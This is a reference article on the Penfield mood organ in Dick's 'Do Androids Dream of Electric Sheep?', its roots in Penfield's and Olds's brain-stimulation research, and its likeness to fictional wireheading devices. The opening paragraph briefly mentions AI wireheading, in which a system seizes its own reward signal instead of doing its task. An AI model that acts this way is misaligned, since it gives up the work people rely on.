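# Philip K. Dick's Penfield mood organ and wireheading

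## What the mood organ does in the novel

The Penfield mood organ is a household appliance in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Its owner dials a number on a console, which electrically stimulates the owner's brain to produce the corresponding emotion or desire. Writers often compare it with wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system for its own sake. The word comes from science fiction, and the idea comes from 1950s experiments in which rats worked for electric current to certain sites in the brain. Artificial intelligence researchers later borrowed the word for a system that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Unlike wireheads, who seek only reward, mood organ owners dial for many other things, and one of them schedules despair.

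The novel is set on an Earth that most people have left. Nobody remembers why World War Terminus began or who won it, but its radioactive dust killed the owls, then the other birds and most other animals, and it still damages the genes and minds of those who stay. The United Nations presses them to emigrate and gives each emigrant an android, an organic humanoid robot, as a servant. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter with the San Francisco police, earns a thousand dollars for each android he kills. His targets have murdered their owners and fled to Earth. The newest androids pass for human, so he identifies them with an empathy test called the Voigt-Kampff scale. He describes scenes, most of them involving harm to animals, while instruments record blushing and small movements of the eye muscles. An android reacts too weakly or too late. The scale measures what psychiatrists in the novel call "flattening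 of affect" (chapter 4). Affect is felt emotion and mood, as distinct from belief. A few human patients might also fail the test, and in the book's first scene a healthy human woman describes her own lack of affect.

### The quarrel over the consoles

At the start of Chapter 1, the mood organ beside Rick's bed wakes him with a small surge of electricity, triggered by its automatic alarm. In the other bed his wife, Iran, opens her eyes, groans and shuts them again. Rick tells her that she set her organ too weak, and that setting C would bring a sleeper to consciousness. His own was set to D, and he gets up well-disposed toward the world. The letters seem to mark increasing strength, though Dick doesn't say so. Iran does not want to be awake, and she tells Rick to keep his hand off her settings.

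His goodwill soon fades. When she objects to his "crude cop's hand," he feels irritable, "although he hadn't dialed for it," and when she calls him a hired murderer, his irritation becomes hostility. The organ sets his starting mood, but an ordinary insult can still change it. Later that morning, Rick leaves home having dialed for a fresh attitude toward his job. At the office he is soon annoyed with his secretary and then depressed, though by his own logic he ought to be guardedly pleased (chapter 3).

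Rick, now angry, goes to his console and hesitates between a thalamic suppressant, which would abolish his rage, and a thalamic stimulant, which would make him angry enough to win the argument. Both act on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Iran watches him and warns that if he dials for more venom, she will dial for the same at the maximum, and they will have a far worse fight than any before. She has her own console, so she can carry out the threat. With these consoles, the size of a quarrel no longer depends on how angry the two people were to begin with. Rick sees that he would gain nothing by going first, and he backs down.

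Rick offers instead to dial the mood on his schedule if Iran will dial the one on hers. The Deckards plan their moods by date, and his for January 3 is a businesslike professional attitude. (The year is 1992 in some editions, including the one quoted in Stanford Law School's *BioSci-Fi*, and 2021 in others, including the source of the online extract *The Penfield Mood Organ* (Dick, 1968).) Iran's entry for the same day is "a six-hour self-accusatory depression." Rick didn't know the organ could produce that, and he thinks scheduling it defeats the purpose of owning a mood organ.

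Rick's wife, Iran, tells him that she muted a television commercial one afternoon and heard the empty apartments around her. Half the building is vacant, which is a good rate of occupancy for the time. She had just dialed 382, a mood Dick never names, and she heard the emptiness "intellectually" but did not feel it. At first she was grateful that they could afford a mood organ. Then she decided it was unhealthy to sense the absence of life everywhere and not react, which people used to consider a sign of mental illness and called "absence of appropriate affect." She experimented with the organ until she found a setting for despair. She now schedules it twice a month, which she thinks is a reasonable amount of time to feel hopeless about staying on Earth.

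Setting 382 took away Iran's feeling about the silence, but she could still hear it, understand what it meant and judge her own calm to be a symptom. She seems to have looked for despair while 382 was still running, since she mentions no change of mood in between. She wanted a feeling that fitted what she already knew. Rick is numb too, though less so, without using the mood organ. He sometimes hears the empty apartments at night, but he has "let the information remain secondhand" about the wholly abandoned buildings in the suburbs.

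Rick does not dispute Iran's reasons, but he worries that despair about everything is self-perpetuating. In a mood like that, he says, "you're apt to stay in it, not dial your way out." Iran has anticipated this and programmed an automatic reset to 481, an awareness of the many possibilities that the future holds for her. Rick has often dialed 481 and has come to rely on it. The depression is supposed to last six hours, but the reset comes after three. Perhaps Iran means to cut the program short, or perhaps Dick made a mistake. He repeats the six-hour figure in chapter 8 and does not mention the reset again.

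The timer does not reassure Rick, who calls any depression dangerous, even one with a cutoff. He proposes that they both dial 104, and that she stay in it while he resets his own console to the businesslike attitude and goes to work. He will then know that she is not at home brooding. Dick never describes what 104 feels like, but it plainly appeals to Rick partly because it would give him peace of mind.

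Then he turns on the television, and Iran calls from the bedroom that she can't stand it before breakfast. Instead of turning it off, he tells her to dial 888, the desire to watch whatever is on. She says she doesn't feel like dialing anything, so he suggests 3, which makes a person want to dial. She wants that least of all. She only wants to sit on the bed and stare at the floor, and as she speaks a great inertia settles over her. She has not touched her console since waking, but her mood closely resembles the depression on her schedule.

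Rick turns up the TV volume. Iran comes in, shuts off the set and gives up, telling him she will be anything he wants and feels bad enough to put up even with ecstatic sexual bliss. She guarded her settings at the start of the scene, but now he leads her back to the bedroom and dials for both of them. He chooses 594 for her, "pleased acknowledgment of husband's superior wisdom in all matters," and a creative and fresh attitude toward his job for himself, which he hardly needs and which isn't what his schedule called for.

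### The settings

The table lists every setting that the Deckards use, plan or mention. All come from chapter 1 except 670, which Iran adds in chapter 22, where she also returns to 3 and 888.

| Setting | What it produces | What happens with it |
|---|---|---|
| C (waking surge) | Gets the sleeper past the threshold of consciousness | Rick recommends it to Iran |
| D (waking surge) | Waking, with goodwill toward the world | Rick's setting that morning |
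| Thalamic suppressant (no number) | Abolishes rage | Rick considers it |
| Thalamic stimulant (no number) | Enough anger to win an argument | Rick considers it; Iran threatens to match it at the maximum |
| 382 | Mood not named; Iran knows of the emptiness and does not feel it | Iran dialed it on an earlier day |
| Despair (no number) | Six hours of self-accusatory depression | Iran schedules it twice a month |
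| 481 | Awareness of the possibilities open in the future; new hope | Iran's automatic reset; Rick uses it often |
| 104 | Not stated | Rick proposes that they share it |
| Businesslike professional attitude (no number) | As named | On Rick's schedule |
| 888 | The desire to watch television, whatever is on | Rick suggests it; Iran declines |
| 3 | The desire to dial | Rick suggests it; Iran refuses |
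| Ecstatic sexual bliss (no number) | As named | Iran says she would endure it |
| 594 | Pleased acknowledgment of the husband's superior wisdom | Rick dials it for Iran |
| Creative and fresh attitude toward work (no number) | As named | Rick dials it for himself |
| 670 | "Long deserved peace" | Iran offers it to Rick in chapter 22 |

Only some of these are moods in the usual sense. Settings 888 and 3 produce desires, and 594 comes close to producing a belief, or at least the pleasure of holding one. As Stanford Law School's post notes, the androids can only simulate empathy, while people using the mood organ really have the emotion they dial. The odd part is that the emotion comes from a number rather than from anything that has happened.

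Dick says very little about the machinery. Each owner has a console with a dial, an alarm, a timer and a printed manual. Iran speaks of her cerebral cortex, and the narrator mentions the thalamic settings and "Penfield artificial brain stimulation," named after the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. The characters have no wires in their heads, and Dick never explains how the current gets from the console to the brain.

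### The device in the rest of the book

Rick is the only person the novel shows dialing, and he does it twice, at the end of that first scene. When he telephones Iran from his car later that day (chapter 8), just after an android has nearly strangled him, he sees in her face the depression she had planned. He asks what became of the 594, the setting he had chosen to make her pleased to acknowledge his wisdom in all matters. "I redialed," she says. "As soon as you left." He tries to tell her about the bounty he has earned, but she doesn't respond. He reflects that most of the androids he has known had more desire to live than his wife.

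The depression also seems to outlast its program. That evening, well past the six hours, Iran still talks of it as something she has, and says that the live goat Rick has just brought home cures it (chapter 15). Dick does not say whether 481 ever came on. By then Rick has had a depression of his own, after the killing of an android opera singer whose voice he admired, and he has treated it by going to the animal dealers instead of his console. He tells Iran he used to think she liked her depressions and could have used the mood organ to snap out of them at any time. Now that he has been depressed himself, he sees that a person that depressed does not care whether she feels better, which is similar to what he had warned her about that morning.

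Outside the home, the same technology is used on people who have not chosen it. In chapter 8 Rick stands in the hall near the apartment of Polokov, an android on his list, and switches on a portable Penfield wave transmitter set to catalepsy, or rigid immobility. By his account it freezes everyone in the vicinity, human and android, while a counterwave aimed at him alone keeps him free to move. Polokov turns out not to be home. In chapter 14 the androids' leader, Roy Baty, builds a Penfield unit into an alarm at the apartment of John Isidore, a man with a mind damaged by the dust who has taken them in. With the gain all the way up, it is meant to radiate such panic at an intruder that no human could stay near it for more than seconds. It would drive Isidore away too, which does not trouble Baty. The androids evidently expect not to panic themselves. When Rick does come, the alarm rings but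 no panic reaches him, and Baty abandons a piece of electronic equipment that he was trying to turn on (chapters 18 and 19). These weapons show that Penfield stimulation can work across a room without physical contact.

The novel's second machine for changing how people feel, the empathy box, works in nearly the opposite way, by joining its users' feelings. A user grips two handles and experiences climbing a barren hill as Wilbur Mercer, the old man at the center of the religion called Mercerism, together with everyone else holding the handles at that moment, on Earth or in the colonies (chapter 2). Unseen enemies throw rocks, and the wounds are real. Isidore lets go with a bleeding arm. Users cannot choose a particular feeling, because the feelings come from whoever else is there. Iran once felt the joy of someone with a new animal, and another time the grief of someone whose animal had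 died. When Rick brings home the goat, she wants to share their happiness through the box at once and says that keeping it would be immoral. Rick objects that they will only exchange their feelings for other people's and lose by it (chapter 15). The mood organ involves no such exchange, because it does not connect its users. The two machines also separate people from androids differently, since Rick's transmitter can freeze an android, but an android cannot make sense of fusion with Mercer (chapter 3).

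By the last chapter, an android has pushed the goat off the roof, six androids have died in a day, and Rick has flown alone into the wasteland to the north. Iran sits at her mood organ with a finger on the dial but can't bring herself to turn it. She thinks that if Rick were here, he would get her to dial 3, and then she would want to dial for something important, perhaps joy, or failing that 888. She refused 3 outright in the morning quarrel and would accept it now only if someone else talked her into it. When someone knocks, she puts down the manual and runs to the door, thinking that if it is Rick, she already has what she would have dialed for.

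Rick has brought home a toad, a species believed extinct, and he is full of wonder until Iran finds the control panel in its belly. She offers him the mood organ, saying he has always got more out of it than she has, but he says he will be all right. A little later she suggests setting 670 to help him rest, and he agrees and lies down. She darkens the windows but sees no need to turn on the organ, and he falls asleep without it. Iran then telephones an order for a pound of artificial flies for the electric toad and, feeling better, makes herself a cup of coffee.

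## Why the device is named after Wilder Penfield

Dick puts Penfield's name on the mood organ, Rick's wave transmitter and the androids' alarm, but never explains who Penfield was. Wilder Penfield (1891–1976) was an American neurosurgeon in Montreal who treated epilepsy by operating on awake patients. He touched the surface of the brain with an electrode and asked them what they felt. They described tingling, flashes of light, voices, music and scenes from the past. They rarely reported an emotion, and when they did, it was nearly always fear. The mood organ's range of emotions has more to do with other researchers' experiments, which Dick knew about and partly credited to Penfield.

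### Surgery on awake patients

Some people with epilepsy get a warning, called an aura, just before a seizure, such as a smell, a tingling arm or a sense that everything is strangely familiar. Penfield thought that the aura came from the place where the seizure started, before the abnormal activity spread. If he could bring on a patient's aura by stimulating one spot, he had probably found the diseased tissue. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes how Penfield opened the skull under local anesthetic, applied a gentle current to one point after another, and listened to what the patient said. He then cut out the suspect tissue, unless it lay too near the regions that handle language. According to the encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves*, he performed 1,132 operations under local anesthesia.

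Feindel gives an example from 1953 in *Role of Brain Science in the Evolution of Epilepsy Surgery*. M.G., a 24-year-old patient, had seizures that began in the right foot and calf. The surgeons found a small tumor and stimulated the area around it. At points 4, 5, 7 and 10 he felt a tingling that began at the hip, moved lower with each point and ended under the foot. At point 8 his calf contracted, as it did at the start of a seizure. The surgeons removed the tumor with a narrow border of cortex, and apart from one attack two days later he had no seizures in the next 42 years. A chart of these numbered points looks a little like a list of the mood organ's settings, although M.G.'s points corresponded to legs, fingers and the face rather than moods.

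Penfield got his most famous results by stimulating the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. In 1934 he did this to a 14-year-old girl, J.V., who cried out that a crowd of people was shouting at her. When he asked about them, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Another patient felt he was in an office, where a man was leaning on a desk with a pencil in his hand. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of these experiments, notes that such experiences stopped as soon as Penfield turned off the current and returned when he turned it back on. Penfield compared the experiences to a strip of film with a soundtrack.

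The "memories" were also uncommon. Penfield and his colleague Phanor Perot published their final account in 1963, and according to The Skeptic's Dictionary, 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield stimulated reported them.

It is doubtful that these experiences were memories. In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that they were more like dreams, which the brain makes up as they happen. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, finds this at least as plausible as Penfield's view. Surgeons now often stimulate the cortex of awake patients while removing brain tumors, yet none has published a case like J.V.'s from those operations in the past half century. In controlled tests, stimulating part of the temporal lobe made patients more likely to "recognize" faces and lines that nobody had shown them. But these doubts hardly affected Penfield's reputation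 in the 1960s, when introductory psychology courses were spreading his findings. Dick could easily have learned, without reading a medical journal, that a surgeon could touch a spot on the brain and cause the patient to have an experience.

### Which emotions Penfield evoked

Maitland Baldwin, a surgeon who trained under Penfield, went through Penfield's case records to see what patients felt. *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man* (Baldwin, 1952) covers 157 operations to remove part of the temporal lobe. Stimulation produced an emotion in six patients, or just under 4%. All six felt fear, sometimes mixed with loneliness or sadness. Baldwin found no response that suggested rage, happiness or joy. At a meeting in January 1953, Penfield described the emotion as "fear or loneliness," according to the minutes, *Meeting on the Temporal Lobe* (1953).

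Baldwin left out patients who were simply afraid of the operation. He also left out a mother who felt uneasy when the current brought back a street scene, because she had been worried about her child in the traffic when she first saw the scene. The six remaining patients knew they had nothing to be afraid of. One was a woman of 35 whose seizures had begun with fear since she was seven. When the surgeon stimulated a point about a centimeter and a half inside her left temporal lobe, she had a frightened feeling like the one before an attack, but stronger than most. She said that she was not afraid of having an attack and that the fear was "independent of myself."

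Baldwin called such feelings "illusions of fear." They are the closest that Penfield's operations came to the mood organ, because the patient's emotion came from the current and had no connection with what she believed about her situation. But the surgeon had not picked fear from a range of possibilities. In nearly every case he had reproduced a feeling that the patient already knew from her own seizures. (One woman did not think that her fright belonged to her attacks.)

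In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado (1969) quotes Penfield as saying that in his experience neither stimulation nor a local epileptic discharge could awaken anger, joy, pleasure or sexual excitement. A W. W. Norton textbook, however, lists "sudden euphoria and exhilaration" among the responses of Penfield's patients. This is hard to reconcile with Penfield's statement or with Baldwin's count, although Penfield kept operating after 1952, so a later case is possible. The list may include the auras of other epileptics, since the textbook cites Dostoyevsky, who had moments of extraordinary happiness before his seizures.

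Penfield suspected that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had no special mechanism for these emotions. In 1969 José Delgado, a physiologist who put electrodes in the brains of animals and patients, thought this was still true, but one of his own cases is evidence against it. An 11-year-old boy with epilepsy said how good he felt after eight of the sixteen times that Delgado's team stimulated one point on the surface of his left temporal lobe. "You can keep me here longer when you give me these," he told the interviewer.

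Later surgeons have found more variety, mostly by using depth electrodes, thin wires inserted deep into the brain rather than placed on its surface. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites one series in which fear still made up 84.4% of the emotional responses. But Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, found happiness about as often as fear. They reviewed 500 epilepsy patients with roughly 10,000 electrode contacts. After they excluded responses that came with auras or other abnormal discharges, 85 contacts, fewer than one in a hundred, had produced an emotion: 35 fear, 37 happiness, 7 depression and 6 anxiety. A manual for a real mood organ would be hard to write, because stimulating the same structure could produce different emotions in different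 patients. Stimulating the left hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, frightened three patients, made a fourth happy and depressed a fifth.

### Olds and Milner's rats

Two other researchers in Montreal, James Olds and Peter Milner, ran the experiment behind wireheading and published it in 1954. Olds noticed that a rat kept going back to the part of an open enclosure where it had received current through an electrode in its brain. As *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts, the researchers quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. They never established exactly where the electrode's tip was, but an x-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain.

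Researchers call this effect brain stimulation reward. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* describes how they later used levers and wheels to map the brain sites that produce it. Some of the most vigorous pressing came from electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers running through the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain.

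Penfield's patients could describe what they felt, but unlike the rats, they did not control the current. Because the rats could not describe anything, their pressing shows only that they wanted more stimulation, though people who retell the story usually assume that the rats were happy.

The rats in the 1954 experiment did not starve themselves to death, although people often say they did. That claim comes from later work, chiefly a 1965 study by Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy. They gave rats one short session a day in which to press a lever for food or a lever for current, and no other chance to eat. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for current and starved. The result is striking, but it depends on making the rats choose between food and current in a limited time.

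### The Hammerstein Mood Organ

Dick invented a mood organ for his novel *We Can Build You* before he wrote *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). According to a Philip K. Dick fan site, the manuscript of *We Can Build You* reached his agents in October 1962, and one publisher after another turned it down. A magazine serialized it in 1969 and 1970, and the book came out in July 1972. The first readers of *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* therefore could not have known that the Penfield mood organ had a predecessor.

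The narrator, Louis Rosen, is a partner in an electronic organ firm that is losing its customers. His partner blames two rival products, the Hammerstein Mood Organ and the Waldteufel Euphoria. In a passage quoted on Science Fiction & Fantasy Stack Exchange, Louis traces the trouble to researchers who mapped the brain in detail in the mid-1960s, and to the work that "Penfield and Jacobson and Olds" did with depth electrodes. "The hypothalamus is where the emotions lie," he explains, and his firm had not taken it into account. Dick sent off the manuscript before the mid-1960s, so the brain mapping Louis describes was set in the future.

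The Hammerstein is a musical kind of organ, with a keyboard of 88 black and white keys. It sends a short-range shock at selected frequencies to particular cells in the player's brain. This would explain how a console could work without wires in the head, something Dick does not explain in the later novel. By trying new combinations of keys, a player can feel emotions that no one would otherwise have had. In theory, one combination might even produce nirvana, and both manufacturers offer a big prize for finding it, though Louis does not suggest that anyone has. Even if players press no more than ten keys at once, they have about five trillion chords to try.

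Louis enjoys playing the Hammerstein, but he insists that it isn't creative and isn't music. By 1968 Dick had replaced the keyboard with a dial and the search for new emotions with a manual of numbered ones. He kept the word "organ", although the joke about musical instruments was mostly gone. He also dropped the brand names Hammerstein and Waldteufel, which are the names of a lyricist and a waltz composer, and named the device after Penfield, a surgeon.

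Of the three scientists on Louis's list, Penfield fits the description least well, and Olds fits it much better. Penfield worked mainly on the surface of the brain. His group did sometimes push an electrode into the temporal lobe, as in the case of the frightened woman, but the discoveries Louis has in mind concern the hypothalamus and the "mid-brain" (which Dick treats as the same region, though anatomists do not).

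"Jacobson" is probably Carl Wilhelm Sem-Jacobsen, a Norwegian psychiatrist who studied patients with depth electrodes in the 1950s. Dick gives no first name, so this identification rests on the surname and the subject. If it is right, Dick had come across research that resembles a mood organ far more than Penfield's does. Delgado summarizes a study, apparently Sem-Jacobsen's, of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. The patients had a total of 643 electrode contacts, mostly in the front part of the brain, and the researchers sorted the contacts by the effect of stimulating them.

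| Response to stimulation | Number of points |
|---|---|
| Relaxation and well-being, sometimes slight sleepiness | 360 |
| Good mood, frequent smiling, slight euphoria | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, with loud laughter | 8 |
| Pleasure on some occasions, displeasure on others | 38 |
| "Orgasm": enjoyment, then no wish for more for a while | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, depression, fear or emotional outbursts | About 200 |

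Over half of the points only made the patient comfortable, and nearly a third were unpleasant. Strong euphoria was rare. The list includes sadness and depression as well as pleasure, so Iran's scheduled despair resembles the laboratory results more than it first appears to. The researchers filmed one patient with a sad expression who smiled whenever they briefly applied the current, then sank back into his usual mood. Ten seconds of stimulation left him happy for much longer. Delgado adds that some psychiatric patients used portable stimulators to treat their own depression, with apparent success. He published this a year after Dick's novel.

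### The 1972 speech

Dick returned to the subject in March 1972 in *The Android and The Human* (Dick, 1972), a speech for a science fiction convention in Vancouver. He reminded his audience of the "brain mapping" that Penfield had recently developed, and said Penfield had located the exact brain centers from which each sensation, emotion and response came. In the next sentence, he said that an electrode in one tiny area puts a laboratory rat into "a state of perpetual bliss."

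Penfield had not located a center for each emotion, and Olds and Milner ran the rat experiment. Dick may not have noticed he was combining two lines of research, or may not have thought it mattered in a speech. Either way, he credited Penfield with the experiment that led to the idea of wireheading.

*My Aunt's Middle Name Was Penfield* (2007), a post on the blog Total Dick-Head by a relative of the surgeon, uses this speech to explain the mood organ's name. The explanation is probably right, but the speech came four years after the novel, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what Dick had in mind in 1968. The 1962 manuscript is better evidence because it treats Penfield and Olds as contributors to a single technology of emotion six years before the Penfield mood organ appeared. Since Dick grouped their work together both before and after he wrote *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, he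 most likely did so while he was writing it. He seems to have used "Penfield" as shorthand for all brain stimulation research, including Olds's experiments on rats.

In the speech, a pessimistic friend is frightened by Penfield's findings, although the same blog post describes Dick himself as deeply frightened. The friend predicts that "they" will soon put electrodes in everyone and make people feel, think and do whatever "they" want. Dick answers with a joke about government procurement. The state would need a billion sets of electrodes and would give the contract to the lowest bidder, who would use secondhand parts. Bored technicians would install the electrodes carelessly. When a senior official died and someone pressed the switch for national grief, the whole population would burst out laughing. Or the wiring would overload and set fire to the White House. Dick then asks whether this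 is just wishful thinking.

Dick sounds more worried about drugs that doctors were already prescribing. He says phenothiazines, a class of tranquilizers, can do "soul" damage, and he says lithium cuts grief, anger and fear down to an acceptable size, so that the patient becomes stable and predictable and feels much the same all day. He saw this as one way to turn a human being into an android, by which he meant a person whom others have made into an instrument. Iran Deckard makes a similar complaint about setting 382, although she dialed it herself.

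## Where the mood organ matches wireheading and where it differs

Dick's novel came out in 1968. The best-known story about wireheading, Larry Niven's "The Organleggers," appeared in the January 1969 issue of the magazine *Galaxy* and was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy." In Los Angeles in 2123, a United Nations detective named Gil Hamilton goes to identify an old friend, the asteroid miner Owen Jennison, who sits dead and grinning in an armchair. A cord connects the wall socket to a small black cylinder in the top of his head. In the extract in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, Niven calls the cylinder a droud, "a current addict's transformer." It fed current to the pleasure center of Jennison's brain, and he starved to death even though the building's supermarket sends food up to any tenant who phones.

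According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), people in Niven's world think those addicted to the current have only themselves to blame, because everyone knows before the operation that addiction will follow. Niven's story gave wireheading its standard picture of self-inflicted ruin, but in it someone uses the current to murder Jennison. His friend Hamilton is right to doubt that he would have chosen such a death.

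### Dates and influence

Dick had drafted his first mood organ, the Hammerstein, by 1962, well before Niven's story. Cordwainer Smith (the pen name of Paul Linebarger) had imagined such a device before either of them. In *Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!* (Smith, 1959), a space captain named Tedesco lies on a cushion of air with his brain's pleasure centers plugged into a current. The rules allow six hours at a time, but he has been plugged in for twenty when he receives a message that Earth is in danger. He struggles to rouse himself, presses the button that turns off the current, and goes to war. When he comes home he reaches for the button again but stops, because thinking about what he has done gives him more pleasure than the current did.

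Daniel Galouye's short novel "Kangaroo Court," published in Worlds of Science Fiction in 1960, eight years before Dick's novel, comes closer to the mood organ. Its characters get drunk on electrical "B-jolts" and wake up with a "charge-over." When the hero needs to sleep, he dials a light sleep-inducing charge at the jolt bar on his ship and takes hold of the electrodes. He can choose a current for a particular effect without having wires in his head.

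A poster in *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, suggests another early candidate, William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch*, published a few months after Smith's story. The poster remembers characters with wired pleasure centers but did not look up the page, and another reader of the book can't recall them, so the evidence is weak.

People often say that Niven coined "wirehead" in "Death by Ecstasy," but one poster in the thread browsed through the story and found only "current addiction." The earliest use the poster found was in "The Defenseless Dead," a Gil Hamilton story from 1973.

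Dick came first, but nothing in these sources shows that he influenced Niven, and the timing makes it unlikely. According to SFF Remembrance, Niven probably wrote "The Organleggers" around the time of the first successful heart transplant, in December 1967. If so, he may have finished it before Dick's novel was published, when the Hammerstein was still in an unsold manuscript. Both writers also knew about Olds's experiments, so they could easily have arrived at their devices separately. Niven's stories mention the rats to explain wireheads, and Dick had named Olds in 1962.

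The person who started the thread remembers a vague reference to "K Dick wireheads" in a novel by John Steakley. If Steakley meant Philip K. Dick, at least one later novelist connected Dick with wireheading, though not necessarily because of the mood organ.

### The devices compared

The table sets the mood organ beside the droud and the two earlier devices.

| | Smith's current (1959) | Galouye's jolts (1960) | Dick's mood organ (1968) | Niven's droud (1969) |
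|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain | Pleasure centers | Not stated | Cortex and thalamus, where Dick specifies | Pleasure center |
| Connection | Plugged into the brain | Electrodes that the user holds | Not explained | Implant and cord |
| Effects on offer | Pleasure | Drunkenness, sleep | Many moods and desires | Pleasure |
| Daily life | Neglected until duty calls | Goes on between binges | Goes on during use | Stops |
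| Who controls it | The user | The user | The user or a spouse | The addict, or in Jennison's case a killer |

The biggest difference is the mood organ's range of settings. A current addict only decides whether to have the current, while the Deckards choose feelings for particular purposes, including waking up, winning an argument and getting through a day's work. They could dial ecstatic sexual bliss whenever they liked, and someone who cared only about pleasure would dial nothing else.

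Dick doesn't explain why bliss has not ruined everyone who owns a mood organ. One possible reason is that enjoying something and wanting more of it can occur separately. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (jefftk, 2012) relays a suggestion that the real experiments may have stimulated desire instead of pleasure, so that a subject would badly want more current without enjoying it. The mood organ seems to offer the two separately, since bliss is a pleasure and setting 888 produces a desire to watch television. If bliss on the mood organ brings no craving with it, a person could enjoy it for an hour and then go to work. This is a guess, but it fits the way the Deckards treat the device as an ordinary household appliance.

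The mood organ also leaves its users able to pay attention. When Hamilton says that nothing in the apartment looks like his friend's, the police inspector suggests that Jennison "didn't notice his surroundings." Iran, under setting 382, noticed her surroundings and could still judge that her calm was wrong. It is hard to imagine Jennison making such a judgment about his own mood with the current on.

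Dick and Niven both imagined devices that let one person stimulate another's brain. In Niven's *Ringworld* novels, the tasp stimulates a person's pleasure center from a distance, without surgery, and using it on someone without asking counts as a violation. Rick's portable Penfield transmitter is similar, but it paralyzes its targets instead of giving them pleasure.

The mood organ and the droud both provide direct affect control, which means changing how a person feels by acting on the brain, without changing the circumstances the feelings are about. This is true even of Iran's despair. She chose that setting to fit the emptiness of her building, but the emptiness has no further part in producing the feeling. If tenants filled every apartment overnight, her console would still give her six hours of despair on schedule.

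### What would the user dial next?

Another way to compare the devices is to treat each setting as a state and ask what a person in that state would dial next. (This illustration is this reference's own and does not come from Dick or Niven.) A state is a trap here if a person in it would either choose it again or not dial at all.

| State | What the person would dial next | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current from a droud | The same again | Niven's addicts, who usually neglect themselves until they die |
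| 382 | Despair | Iran's experiment |
| Despair | Nothing | Rick's warning that a person tends to stay in it |
| Inertia that nobody dialed | Nothing | Iran in chapters 1 and 22 |
| 3, the desire to dial | Joy, or failing that 888 | Iran's own guess in chapter 22 |
| 888, the desire to watch television | Perhaps nothing, while the set is on | Inference from the description |
| 594, pleasure in the husband's wisdom | Despair | Iran redials once Rick has left |

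Both the droud and despair trap people. The droud addict stays because he wants the pleasure he already has, while a person in despair stays because he doesn't want anything enough to reach for the mood organ's dial, as Rick comes to see after his own depression.

This affects whether a timer would help. Iran sets hers before the despair begins, and it should work, because a person who can't be bothered to dial probably can't be bothered to cancel a timer either. But an addict has a strong reason to cancel one. The rule evidently did not stop Tedesco, who ran fourteen hours over his limit. Even if a timer did cut off a droud, the addict would presumably turn the droud straight back on.

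Iran's timer has a different weakness. It covers only the depressions she plans. Her inertia in the first scene and her listlessness in the last chapter both come on unplanned, so she has programmed no reset for either.

Iran changes the dial from 594 as soon as her husband goes out. That setting should also be a trap, since a woman who is pleased to acknowledge her husband's superior wisdom would be expected to leave the dial where he put it. The setting may be weak, or she may have wishes that the organ doesn't affect, but either way a setting does not completely determine what its user does next. Smith makes a similar assumption about pleasure, since Tedesco's sense of duty survives twenty hours of bliss and he turns off the current himself. Even Niven allows an exception in Louis Wu, a hero of the *Ringworld* novels, who gives up the current. Whether a state traps someone depends on which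 of their other desires remain active.

### Setting 3 and the desire to have a desire

Setting 3 makes a person want to dial, which seems to offer a way out of inertia, but the person has to dial it first. When Rick suggests it, Iran objects to the desire itself, not the effort of turning the knob. She says that wanting to dial is "the most alien drive I can imagine."

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided useful terms for this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), three years after the novel. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and has no wish to take the drug, but would like to feel their craving to understand them better, which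 a mood organ could make possible.

Setting 3 gives a person a first-order desire, the desire to dial. To choose it for that effect, she must already want to want to dial, which is a second-order desire. In chapter 1 Iran has neither desire. Rick treats her reluctance as something the organ can fix, like a lack of interest in television, and misses that she doesn't want it fixed.

By chapter 22, Iran seems to wish Rick were there to get her to dial 3. She now appears to have the second-order desire she lacked before, but she still doesn't dial. Similarly, Frankfurt's unwilling addict wishes to be free of his craving but still takes the drug.

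Setting 3 is not strictly a paradox, though, because people often do things they have no desire to do. A patient can swallow a pill without wanting it. Soon after refusing 3, Iran gives in and says she will dial anything Rick wants, though she feels no better. She only needed a strong enough motive to dial, and giving up the argument apparently provided one.

Another person can also break the circle. Rick does not share Iran's inertia, so he can turn her dial for her, but then he chooses the setting. If he had dialed 3, he would have overridden her refusal, but she could then have picked the next setting herself. He dialed 594 instead. Any satisfaction she then expressed with his decision would have been poor evidence that he had decided well, because 594 makes her pleased with whatever he decides. jefftk raises a similar difficulty about forcing people to wirehead. Once they have tried the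 stimulation, they may object to stopping it more strongly than they objected to starting.

In a sense, a timer also leaves the choice to someone else, the earlier Iran who programmed it. She is better placed to choose than Rick because she knew what she wanted the despair for and how much of it she could stand. But she had to choose in advance, whereas Rick can respond to a mood nobody foresaw, if he is at home and not depressed himself. On the day of the novel he is out and depressed.

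### Wireheading in artificial intelligence

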